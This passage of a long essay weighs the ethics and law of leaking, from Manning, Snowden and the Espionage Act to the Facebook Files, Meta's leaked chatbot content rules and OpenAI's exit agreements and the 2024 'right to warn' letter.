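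Other examples come from outside the government. The Committee to Protect Journalists said that an Ethiopian journalist fled the country after the unedited cables named him, although WikiLeaks accused the committee of distorting the case. Chinese nationalists hunted online for people who had met American diplomats, according to the cables, and some called for violence against them. Two Zimbabwean army commanders faced an investigation for talking to the American ambassador. According to Democracy Now!, Carr thought the main damage was to relations with foreign governments and Afghan villagers. That could harm informants too, if villagers who expected exposure stopped reporting threats. The detail in the Iraq logs on how American forces were organised also alarmed Carr, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manning’s disclosures imperiled U.S. troops, ex-general says* (2013).

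A British judge refused to extradite Assange in January 2021 because of the risk of suicide, but rejected the argument that free speech protected the naming of informants. The High Court reversed the refusal, and the case was still under appeal when Assange pleaded guilty in June 2024 to a single charge of conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. The American judge imposed no prison time beyond the 62 months Assange had already spent in a British jail. She noted that the government had identified no personal victim, and took this to mean that the publications had led to no known physical injury. This is strong evidence against the claim that WikiLeaks caused deaths, but it doesn't cover the harm to families who had to move.

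In Snowden's case, there is no public evidence that anyone died or was injured because the journalists published a name. None of the six employees seemed to be working undercover, but the Associated Press found home addresses for several of them. The harm to one of Snowden's colleagues is clearer. The New York Times' *N.S.A. Forces Out Civilian Employee With Snowden Tie* (2014) reported that the agency had removed a civilian employee after an investigation into who was accountable for the leak. American officials also say that the disclosures helped terrorists and foreign governments avoid surveillance. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because the evidence is secret.

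The two methods probably differed more in the danger they created for named people than in the number of deaths anyone can prove. Part of that difference came from the material, since Manning's documents named many foreigners who had spoken to Americans in confidence, whereas many of Snowden's described surveillance systems and legal powers. Snowden's archive would still have been far more dangerous if published unedited, and the journalists had to keep thousands of unpublished files safe.

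### What the public gained

Manning's material exposed information that the government had withheld from the people affected. A video showed an American helicopter crew killing about a dozen people in Baghdad in 2007, including two employees of Reuters, which had asked for the footage and not received it. Iraq Body Count, which records civilian deaths, estimated that the Iraq logs included about 15,000 deaths it had not known of. One cable contained a United Nations official's account of a 2006 raid in which American troops allegedly handcuffed and shot a family, including five young children. An American inquiry had cleared the troops, but after the cable came out, the Iraqi government said it would look at the case again.

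These examples support publishing a lot of material. Nobody can count unrecorded deaths from ten selected reports, and the cable about the raid attracted attention only in August 2011, nine months after the newspapers began choosing what to print. But the examples do not support publishing informants' names, because the Iraq logs were useful with the names removed.

The legal effects of Snowden's disclosures are easier to trace. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to one of the NSA's surveillance programmes because the people who brought it could not prove that the agency was likely to intercept their communications. In March the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, told the Senate that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. The first story from Snowden's files, in June, reproduced a secret court order requiring the phone company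 Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day, showing who called whom, when and for how long. Campaigners who were Verizon customers could now show that this collection affected them.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law the government relied on had never authorised the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Congress ended the bulk collection the following month with the USA FREEDOM Act, which also allowed independent lawyers to argue before the secret surveillance court. A second appeals court held in 2020 that the programme had been illegal and might have been unconstitutional, although it upheld the convictions in the case before it. The EU's highest court struck down a data-transfer agreement with the United States in 2015, in a case prompted by Snowden's revelations. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Britain's bulk interception had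 violated the rights to privacy and free expression.

The country probably lost very little security by ending the phone programme. A federal privacy board with access to classified material found no case involving a terrorist threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. Other surveillance continued, and in 2018 and 2024 Congress renewed the law that authorises much of the NSA's interception of foreigners' messages.

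The most important domestic reform depended largely on one short court order, so it is hard to use that reform to justify taking the rest of the archive. The House committee complained that most of the documents had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Snowden's defenders can reply that the European rulings depended on other documents, and that an insider cannot know in advance which page will matter in court. That is a reason to give journalists some choice, but hardly a reason to give them a million and a half documents, if Snowden really took that many.

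### The Espionage Act

American law makes almost none of these distinctions. Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917, mainly with spies in mind. The section that prosecutors use most against leakers, the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, covers documents and information "relating to the national defense". Anyone who deliberately gives such information to a person not entitled to receive it commits a crime if they have reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Each offence carries up to ten years in prison. The section does not mention classification labels such as "secret" and "top secret", but a label helps prosecutors show that the information was sensitive and that the defendant knew it.

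It also does not distinguish a reporter from a foreign spy. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017) says that prosecutors used to reserve these laws almost entirely for people who helped foreign agents, but had more recently charged people who gave material to the press and claimed a public-spirited motive. Vladeck (2015), in *Prosecuting Leaks under U.S. Law*, counted only three publicly known leak prosecutions before 2009. Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor, was the seventh official charged under President Obama. He pleaded guilty in 2014 to telling a Fox News reporter about a report on North Korea and agreed to 13 months in prison.

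Kim's case also made later prosecutions easier. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Eases Prosecutors’ Burden of Proof in Leak Cases*, the judge ruled that prosecutors did not have to show that the information could cause damage, only that the defendant had reason to believe it could. Kim's lawyers objected that this would let the government punish the disclosure of anything it had classified, even information that should not have been classified.

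The United States has no public-interest defence, which would let a defendant argue that the disclosure did more good than harm. In 1973, the judge would not let Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, tell the jury why he had copied them. Constitutional arguments have not helped defendants much either. Kitrosser and Schulz (2021) found only one appellate opinion on whether prosecuting a leak to the media violates the right to free speech. That 1988 opinion went against Samuel Morison, who had sent spy-satellite photographs to a magazine, and lower courts have routinely followed it.

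A military court sentenced Manning to 35 years, and President Obama commuted the sentence after she had spent seven years in confinement. Snowden, who has lived in Russia since 2013, has offered to return if he can argue a public-interest defence at trial. Canada allows a limited version of this defence, mainly for people who reveal an official's crime after trying official channels. Such a defence would not excuse every disclosure, and a jury might well acquit Snowden over the Verizon order but convict him over files on foreign military targets.

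### The official channels

American officials often say that Snowden should have used the official channels. Snowden says he raised his concerns with colleagues and superiors. The NSA released an e-mail he had sent to its lawyers, which the agency said only asked a legal question and alleged no wrongdoing. In 2013 the channels offered a contractor little protection from retaliation. They were also poorly suited to challenging a programme that judges on the secret court had approved and some members of Congress already knew about, and they could hardly fix the public's lack of knowledge, which was part of the problem.

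Intelligence staff can report to their agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, or to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, whose office has published its procedures (IC OIG, 2026). If the complaint is an "urgent concern", roughly a serious abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If it does not, the employee can still take it to the committees, but must follow the director's instructions for doing so securely.

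The office received seven such complaints between October 2025 and March 2026 and sent none of them to Congress. It found that three were not urgent concerns and that two came from people who had no right to use the procedure. One was withdrawn, and another was still open. One of the rejected complaints was about an ordinary employment dispute, so these figures don't prove that the office was ignoring serious problems. Protection from retaliation is slow, however. The office had 28 requests under review for a panel to reconsider retaliation claims. It finished six retaliation investigations and upheld only one, in part.

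A complaint from May 2025 shows how the process can stall. It accused Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, of withholding access to classified information for political reasons (Newsday, 2026). Congressional leaders received it in February 2026. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026) says that Gabbard had still not told the complainant how to contact the committees, and that the administration cited executive privilege to withhold the intelligence report behind the complaint. Klepper's *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (2026) reports that Gabbard's office denied delaying the complaint. The first inspector general to review it did not think the allegation about withholding access was credible, and the next told lawmakers that he would not have called the complaint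 urgent (Newsday, 2026). Gabbard may therefore have done nothing wrong, but the law gave the subject of a complaint a role in passing it on, which is a bad design even when the subject is innocent.

The watchdogs are also less secure than they were. President Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). In September 2026 the Pentagon was running a sweeping leak investigation that Representative Jason Crow called part of an "effort to create fear" (CBS News, *Rep. Jason Crow says Congress hasn't been briefed on Hegseth leak investigation*, 2026).

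### If AI work became classified

Some AI researchers may soon come under these rules. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that during 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, says all three paused. It also says the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research at AI companies and to demand a first look at significant results. The proposed secrecy rules became public through a leak by two people who spoke to Reuters on condition of anonymity.

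Cryptography is probably the best case for secrecy in AI. Details of an encryption weakness would help thieves and foreign spies long before every bank and hospital could replace its software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the government is right to decide who sees such work. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, replied that foreign companies will do the same research anyway and that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math".

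The case for secrecy about the government's own decisions is weaker. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported that federal agencies were already facing a lawsuit over how little they reveal about their safety tests of frontier models. The government could disclose how many models it has blocked, and broadly why, without revealing how to break a code.

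An AI employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement today mainly risks losing their job and being sued, unless they take trade secrets. If the research were classified, they could go to prison for up to ten years on each count for leaking it. A separate section of the law covers classified information about codes and communications intelligence, and it does not require prosecutors to show that the leaker had reason to expect harm.

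Employees would also have far fewer people to tell. Journalists, third-party evaluators and board members without clearance would not be entitled to the information. Many AI researchers are not American, and one of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might be unable to see their own work once the government classified it. People who receive clearances usually sign lifelong agreements to submit their writing for review, so a former employee could not simply resign and write about what they had seen. The Justice Department sued for the proceeds of Snowden's memoir because he had not submitted it for review.

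The official channels might not be open to them either. One of the two complainants whom the IC OIG turned away for lack of standing had accused a defence contractor of misusing top-secret information to make products it sold to foreign militaries. The urgent-concern procedure covers only current and former employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies, and the complainant's employer did not qualify. The office passed the complaint to other investigators, but the complainant could not use the procedure's route to Congress. An AI researcher with a clearance could be in the same position unless their employer had a contract with an agency such as the NSA.

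Under a 2009 executive order, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so most of a private company's research could be classified only if it first came under government control, for example through a contract. The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's proposals would be binding or who would enforce them.

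Suppose, though, that a developer's weapons tests did become classified, and an employee learned that the company had skipped one. Telling a reporter only that the test never happened would not help anyone build a weapon. The employee might still be prosecuted, and could not argue in court that the public had needed to know. If they were entitled to file an urgent concern instead, a credible complaint would have to go through the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, who also leads President Trump's task force on AI.

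## Documents from inside Meta: the 2021 Facebook Files and the 2025 chatbot rules

Disclosing a company's secrets is usually less dangerous for the source than disclosing a government's. In 2021, while Frances Haugen was preparing to leak tens of thousands of pages of internal Facebook documents, people told her she would go to jail and brought up Snowden and Manning. In *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect One Year* (Hendrix, 2022), Horwitz, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter she worked with, recalled wondering what was wrong with the people who had warned her. Haugen had no security clearance, and the Espionage Act was irrelevant to her case. In 2025 Horwitz, by then at Reuters, reported on a single leaked document containing the rules for AI chatbots at the same company, which had renamed itself Meta.

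### Haugen's route to the public

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager working on political misinformation. She met Horwitz in December 2020, around the time the company dissolved its Civic Integrity team, and left Facebook in May 2021. She chose Horwitz partly because he seemed less sensationalistic than the alternatives, according to *Inside the big Facebook leak*, a *New York Times* column reprinted in Deccan Herald.

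Haugen spoke to a reporter well before she went to a regulator. Her lawyer, John Tye, had founded Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit that represents insiders. In The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021), Tye says his first advice was to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors. Haugen hesitated because she did not want to treat Facebook as an adversary. Tye argued that filing would bring legal protection from retaliation and that the SEC was one of the agencies most likely to act. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. Because the United States had no regulator for ranking algorithms, they had to present harm to teenagers, somewhat awkwardly, as a failure to tell shareholders the truth.

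The *Journal* published the first of 11 major articles on 13 September 2021. Haugen gave her name on the television programme *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. On 7 October she offered redacted documents to a group that grew to include 17 other American news organisations, and most of them held their stories until 25 October. She wanted more coverage of countries where few people speak English. Her press team had also warned her that outlets left out of the story would focus their coverage on her, which was a sensible worry but had little to do with the public interest.

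Few employees could afford to do this. By early October Whistleblower Aid had spent more than $250,000 on the case, partly on a team to redact the documents before Congress received them. Haugen also had savings to live on. Even so, she told Horwitz that she had not known how to choose between lawyers, that Whistleblower Aid was not necessarily a good fit, and that the process had come close to disaster. *60 Minutes* obtained the SEC complaints from a congressional source and published them, although Haugen says she never gave permission.

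### What the research showed

Many of the documents were about ranking, the process that determines which posts each user sees first. In 2018 Facebook announced that it would give priority to "meaningful social interactions" over time spent on the site. One internal report found that the more negative comments a piece of content provoked, the more traffic its link was likely to get. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* reports that Facebook's software had counted an "angry" reaction as worth five likes. By 2019 the company's data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news, and Facebook eventually cut the reaction's weight to zero. The documents therefore showed that the company knew about a problem and had fixed at least part of it.

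The findings on teenagers attracted more attention. In Facebook's own research, 13.5 per cent of teenage girls on Instagram said the app worsened thoughts of suicide and self-injury, and 17 per cent said it worsened eating problems. Instagram replied that on 11 of 12 issues, teenage girls who struggled with the issue said the app made it better rather than worse.

Both statements can be true. Suppose that of 100 girls, 17 say Instagram makes a problem worse, 25 say it makes it better and 58 say it makes no difference. A critic can quote the 17, and the company can answer that more girls reported an improvement. Neither number proves that Instagram caused anything, since the girls were reporting their own impressions.

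Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, made a broader version of this complaint in a note to staff on 5 October, reprinted in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More*. He wrote that critics had taken the research out of context to build "a false narrative that we don't care". His complaint about context is reasonable, but it supports releasing more of the research. A group of academics argued in Slate's *Academic Researchers Need Access to the Facebook Papers* that scholars with access could tell the public where the internal research was and was not conclusive. Haugen had given the *Journal* permission to publish the documents in full, but the paper chose not to.

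### Who removed the names

The SEC received the documents with names included. Haugen's lawyers then prepared a redacted set for Congress, which the news organisations also used. Fortune (2021) reported that the redactions covered the names of Facebook users and low-level employees. The SEC could therefore question a researcher whom the public could not identify.

The lawyers' redactions were incomplete. Alex Kantrowitz, a journalist in the group, called the copies "poorly redacted" and said that nobody could simply post them online (*I'm in the consortium possessing the leaked Facebook documents. Let's dissolve it*, Nieman Lab, 2021). The Verge withheld one document because it contained an employee's full name, according to an editor's note in *Eight things we learned from the Facebook Papers*.

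Removing names also had drawbacks. A former Facebook employee told Platformer that many of the documents were posts on the company's internal social network, where anyone could comment on anything, often while avoiding their real work. Without names and job titles, a reporter could not tell a considered warning from a stray opinion. Gizmodo, a technology news site, could not ask individual employees for comment because it did not know who they were, so the redaction that protected junior staff from exposure also took away their chance to explain what they had meant.

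Kantrowitz wanted the group to redact the documents properly and release them to everyone. Gizmodo took on this work in November 2021, with a committee of five academic researchers and a technologist from the American Civil Liberties Union. Gizmodo's *We're Making the Facebook Papers Public. Here's Why and How* (2021) sets out its criteria:

- It would publish as much as possible in the public interest while keeping the cost to individuals' privacy low.
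- It would not give criminals and spies a guide to defeating Facebook's defences against propaganda. The site thought this needed more careful review than privacy did.
- Local experts would review any document about another country.
- The documents that needed the fewest redactions would probably come out first.

At Harvard, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney led a similar project, FBarchive, after someone anonymously sent her laboratory a set of the documents. According to *FBarchive* in The Journalist's Resource, her team removed the names of people who could expect privacy, such as a software engineer outside top management, but kept those of senior executives, politicians and celebrities.

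| Version | What the editors removed | How much they released |
|---|---|---|
| Copies for Congress and the press, autumn 2021 | Names of users and low-level employees | Mostly articles based on the documents, with few of the documents themselves |
| Gizmodo, April 2022 to June 2023 | Personal details of users and low-level employees; some methods for fighting sex trafficking, disinformation and voter manipulation | About 180 of more than 1,300 documents |
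| FBarchive, fully open since October 2023 | Names of people with an expectation of privacy | More than 800 documents, in about 20,000 images, for anyone who registers |

The Gizmodo total is the sum of the batches listed in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues. Gizmodo published about 14 per cent of the collection in 19 months, and at that rate it would have needed more than 11 years to publish everything. It had also started with the easier documents. A newsroom can publish a large archive carefully, but a source cannot assume that anyone will finish the job.

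Harvard asked Meta about redactions, and the company requested more than 800. The archive's team made about 160, nearly all to remove the names of low-level employees or outsiders, according to *Disinformation scholar accuses Harvard of muzzling her work related to Facebook* (Bajak, 2023). This is a good model for dealing with an organisation whose documents have leaked. Meta seems to have identified a fair number of people who deserved protection, but Harvard made the decisions and rejected about four-fifths of the requests. The State Department could have protected more people in 2010 if it had been willing to discuss redactions with WikiLeaks in the same way.

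Joan Donovan, a researcher, had planned a more ambitious archive at Harvard. She accused the university of dismantling her team around the time that a foundation run by Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave Harvard $500 million. The Kennedy School, where she worked, denied that the donor had interfered and said it had received none of the money. It also said that its rules required a faculty member to lead her project and that it could not find one. Even if the school is right, a host with financial ties to the company will attract this suspicion.

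### Did the leak make research less candid?

Zuckerberg's more serious objection in the note was that attacking companies for studying their own effects on the world sends the message that "it's safer not to look at all". After a leak, lawyers may tell researchers to avoid awkward subjects, so the company finds fewer problems and its users are worse off. Even a leak justified by what it revealed could have this effect.

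One reply is that secret research does the public limited good. IDDP's *Nobody Can See Into Facebook* (2021) points out that the company's researchers sign nondisclosure agreements, so the problems they found might never have become public without Haugen. But users can benefit from research they never hear about, as they presumably did when Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions.

Haugen acknowledged that Facebook's culture of openness had made her disclosure possible, and that some former colleagues might accuse her of ruining it. Horwitz replied that employees had been complaining about the end of that openness before she leaked anything. Not everyone stopped speaking frankly at once. On the evening of Zuckerberg's note, Arturo Béjar, who worked part-time on user safety at the company, emailed him about what he saw as a critical gap in how the company approached harm. Béjar had already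 raised it with three other senior executives. The email, *Gap in our understanding of harm and bad experiences* (Bejar, 2023), became public two years later, when Béjar became a whistleblower too.

The main evidence that research did suffer became public in September 2025, when six current and former Meta employees revealed that they had made a disclosure to Congress, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission. *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim* (Silberling, 2025) reports their allegation that Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children, politics and harassment, six weeks after Haugen's leak. According to Inquirer's *Former Meta researchers* (2025), lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed studies. A letter from senators, published by the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, cites exhibits in which staff were told not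 to ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image, both subjects of the research that had embarrassed the company in 2021.

Meta denies a pattern of suppression and says it has approved numerous studies of young people's safety, according to AllMind's *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*, a news summary. Meta's account and the whistleblowers' are compatible, because a company can approve many studies and still block the most worrying ones. The six whistleblowers chose to come forward, so they are not a representative sample of Meta's researchers. A count of the studies that Meta proposed, ran and stopped before and after 2021 would be much better evidence. The senators asked Meta for all its internal research on safety risks and on users under 13, and for its policies on reviewing research proposals, according to *Blackburn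 Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

On present evidence, the leak probably made some research at Meta less candid, but that does not show that Haugen should have kept quiet. If it did, any company could make disclosure wrong by threatening to stop studying its products, and the companies most willing to carry out the threat would get the most secrecy. Internal research can also reach the public through lawsuits. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and awarded the state $375 million. American courts can order companies to hand over internal documents in such cases, so company lawyers would have reason to discourage research even if no employee ever leaked again.

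Meta's treatment of the later whistleblowers may have been a stronger deterrent than Haugen's leak. Grassley (2026), a Republican senator, published a letter from lawyers for two of the six, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge. Both had given Congress their evidence under pseudonyms while working at Meta, which dismissed them in 2026. The lawyers allege retaliation, but Meta told DeFriez that a reorganisation had eliminated his job.

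A Senate committee had published the two men's declarations without their names. The lawyers say Meta could still identify them, partly because the declarations described their roles and the concerns they had raised inside the company. The *Washington Post* had also quoted word for word from a message sent to DeFriez personally. Jigsaw identification means working out who someone is by combining the details left in a redacted document with other information. An employer has more of that information than anyone else, so details that mean nothing to the public may immediately identify a source to their manager.

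### The chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published its story on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. Horwitz (2025) revealed in *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports* that the rules allowed romantic conversations with children. One example of acceptable language described an eight-year-old as a "work of art". The rules also let chatbots produce false medical information and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

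Meta's document set the outer limit of what a chatbot could do. It noted that "acceptable" answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", as eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* reported. But a limit that permits flirting with an eight-year-old is clearly in the wrong place. Evelyn Douek, a law professor quoted by Stanford Law School's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025), distinguished between a platform that allows users to post troubling material and one that produces it. Facebook could blame users for much of what Haugen's documents described, but the chatbots' replies came from Meta's own product.

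Reuters authenticated the document by sending questions to Meta, which confirmed that it was real. Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, a reprint of the Reuters story, reports that Meta also said it had removed the passages on romantic role-play with children after receiving the questions. The most harmful rule was therefore gone before the public read about it. Six months earlier, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had told employees that leaks made the company less likely to change, but this leak brought about a change within days.

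Meta called the passages an error, but its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them. The reviewers may have missed a few lines in 200 pages, but then they may also have missed other problems in the document. Within weeks the company announced that its chatbots would no longer discuss self-harm or have romantic conversations with teenagers. In The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025), a spokesperson admits that the earlier guidelines were inadequate and calls the new measures "interim changes".

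The day after the story appeared, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and told Meta to preserve its records and hand over relevant documents. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he complained that the company had retracted the rules only after they came to light. Senator Markey urged Meta to keep minors off its chatbots altogether, as he had before the leak.

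The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found it understandable but frustrating that Meta had kept the document confidential. He called such rules some of the best documentation of how these systems can be expected to behave, and wished AI companies were more open about them. If Meta had published its rules, outsiders could have objected to this one without anyone risking their job.

### An archive and a single document

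The source of the chatbot rules has never come forward. Sagar's worry about the motives of anonymous sources hardly applies here, since Meta had confirmed the document and anyone could see what was wrong with the rule. Anonymity even had an advantage, because it left Meta with no named source to discuss. Haugen's critics had spent time on her Democratic publicist and on who was paying her expenses.

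Haugen's decision to identify herself was more useful because her documents needed explaining. She could tell senators how a ranking system worked and answer their questions about it. An anonymous source cannot easily do that, or say how often Meta's chatbots had flirted with children, as the company's rules allowed.

The chatbot document also put few private people at risk. Reuters could report which departments had approved the rules without naming a junior employee or quoting a user's conversation. It did mention Meta's chief ethicist, who can be identified from the title alone. That seems fair because the ethicist's job was to judge such rules, though approving a long document does not prove that the ethicist had read or supported every line.

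Both of Zuckerberg's objections are weaker for leaked rules than for leaked research. A survey result can mislead without the rest of the survey, but a rule permitting romantic talk with children needs little context. And while a company can stop studying teenagers' body image, it cannot easily train chatbots without telling its contractors what to allow. It might write vaguer rules to protect itself, but contractors would find them harder to follow.

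An insider who can prove the wrong with one policy document should therefore disclose only that document. Haugen could not do this for the problem that worried her most. She believed that Facebook's neglect of safety in poorer countries, where it was the only internet many people had, could lead to millions of deaths. No single document could have established this, because the evidence lay in patterns across years of research on many countries. Most of the articles about her documents covered other subjects.

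## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 call for a right to warn

A company can also use contracts to try to prevent disclosures. For years OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, in which they promised never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose pay they had already earned. The public found out in May 2024, after the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and other former employees gave documents to a reporter.

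### How the agreements worked

OpenAI's employees often received most of their pay as equity, a stake in the company. Equity vests over time, and employees generally assume that nobody can take it back once it has vested. Vox obtained hundreds of pages of documents and found that, under the incorporation papers of the company that held OpenAI's equity, departing employees would lose their vested equity unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days.

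A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past disputes, so a new employee who noticed this condition had little reason to worry. OpenAI's version contained a good deal more. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, quotes the main terms:

- Former employees could not make disparaging statements about OpenAI to anyone in a way calculated to harm its reputation.
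- They had to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever".
- If they broke these promises, they were liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur.

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, Vox's first report on the subject, said that even admitting the exit agreement existed would breach it. This made the silence of former employees misleading, because if hundreds of people leave a company and hardly any criticise it, outsiders will probably conclude that they have few complaints.

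OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to decide whether to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit agreements expired after seven days, although the incorporation papers allowed 60. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing could affect their equity and that OpenAI was "doing things by the book". A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

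One former employee hired a lawyer and still refused to sign. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead said he would be unable to sell it. Because the company was private, employees could sell only at occasional events called tender offers, and the company had absolute discretion over who took part. It could therefore make someone's equity nearly worthless to them without canceling it. In at least two tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity while current employees could sell up to $10 million, according to a CNBC report that the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #8*.

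It is hard to know how much criticism the agreements prevented. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, said she had signed one when she left OpenAI and had assumed it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to keep people quiet, because they cover anything an employee learned at work. A non-disparagement clause adds a further restriction only when the criticism rests on public information. Barnes also mentioned informal pressure, such as the fear that a company would make life harder for a critic's former colleagues.

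### What Kokotajlo risked

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting, and resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to build very capable AI responsibly. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise OpenAI mattered more than the equity, which made up about 85 per cent of the family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* cites press estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million. At the lower estimate, giving up the equity would have left the family with about $300,000.

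He gained less freedom than might be expected, given how much he gave up. He had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined, so he still could not reveal the company's secrets, and he said in May that he wasn't yet sure what criticism he would want to make. Under De George's test, he was not obliged to refuse, since he had no strong evidence that refusing would achieve anything.

Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. OpenAI contacted him within three hours of Vox's first story, according to AIWI, and the next day Sam Altman promised not to cancel anyone's equity. But Kokotajlo could not have known this would happen when he refused to sign. People who signed were not necessarily greedy or timid, because most had nothing urgent to say and would have given up a great deal of money for a right they might never use.

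### The documents and the people who signed them

Altman's post of 18 May 2024 apologised for the threat to equity. He said that OpenAI had never carried it out and that he had not known about it. Four days later Vox published documents with executives' signatures on them:

| Document | Who signed it |
|---|---|
| Letter telling leavers to sign a release within 60 days or lose their equity | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
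| The non-disparagement and secrecy agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
| Incorporation papers allowing the company to cancel vested equity, dated 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive |

Kwon had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. OpenAI did not answer Vox's question about whether the signatures contradicted Altman's statement.

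Chief executives sign many documents, so Altman may have been telling the truth. But if he was, he approved papers without knowing that they let his company take back its employees' pay. The public has reason to care about that too, since he asks for its trust.

Vox was right to name the four executives. They had signed the documents as part of their jobs, and readers could judge Altman's public claim only if they knew who had signed. The executives also had a press office to answer for them. Vox did not name the staff who had sent the emails about deadlines. Those emails were evidence of pressure no matter who wrote them, and the writers were probably following instructions.

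The former employees who supplied the documents may have broken a promise of secrecy. If so, that promise had very little moral weight, because its main purpose was to hide the other promises. The leak also seems to have done the public no harm, because standard contracts contain no users' conversations and no instructions for building a weapon.

On 22 May OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from theirs, unless the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Some of its emails to former employees said that it was releasing them from the clause, but others said only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, which left it able to change its mind. Jeremy Schlatter, a former employee, noticed that his email released him from the promise not to criticise OpenAI but not from the promise to keep the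 agreement secret, so he had to ask for permission to say that he had been released.

Former employees began to speak more openly. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that the brief accused the company of abandoning its non-profit roots. Under the old exit terms, they would have had to consider whether filing it might ruin them financially. Other companies could still write similar contracts, but a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would make them unenforceable.

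### The right to warn

Kokotajlo was one of the thirteen people who published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and all four who still did so signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles, which Zvi reprints in full:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
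2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

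Under the last principle, employees should be free to take their concerns to the public until an adequate anonymous process exists, and once it does, they should use it first. The signatories also accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, called this request "obviously crazy". He supported some form of whistleblower protection, but thought the letter would let safety staff disclose any secrets they saw fit to, including potentially dangerous ones. He also thought it would damage trust. In his view, AI companies had tolerated a lot of public worrying by their staff on the understanding that nobody would leak, and product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected the discussions to become public. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues included her in launch discussions,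 knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

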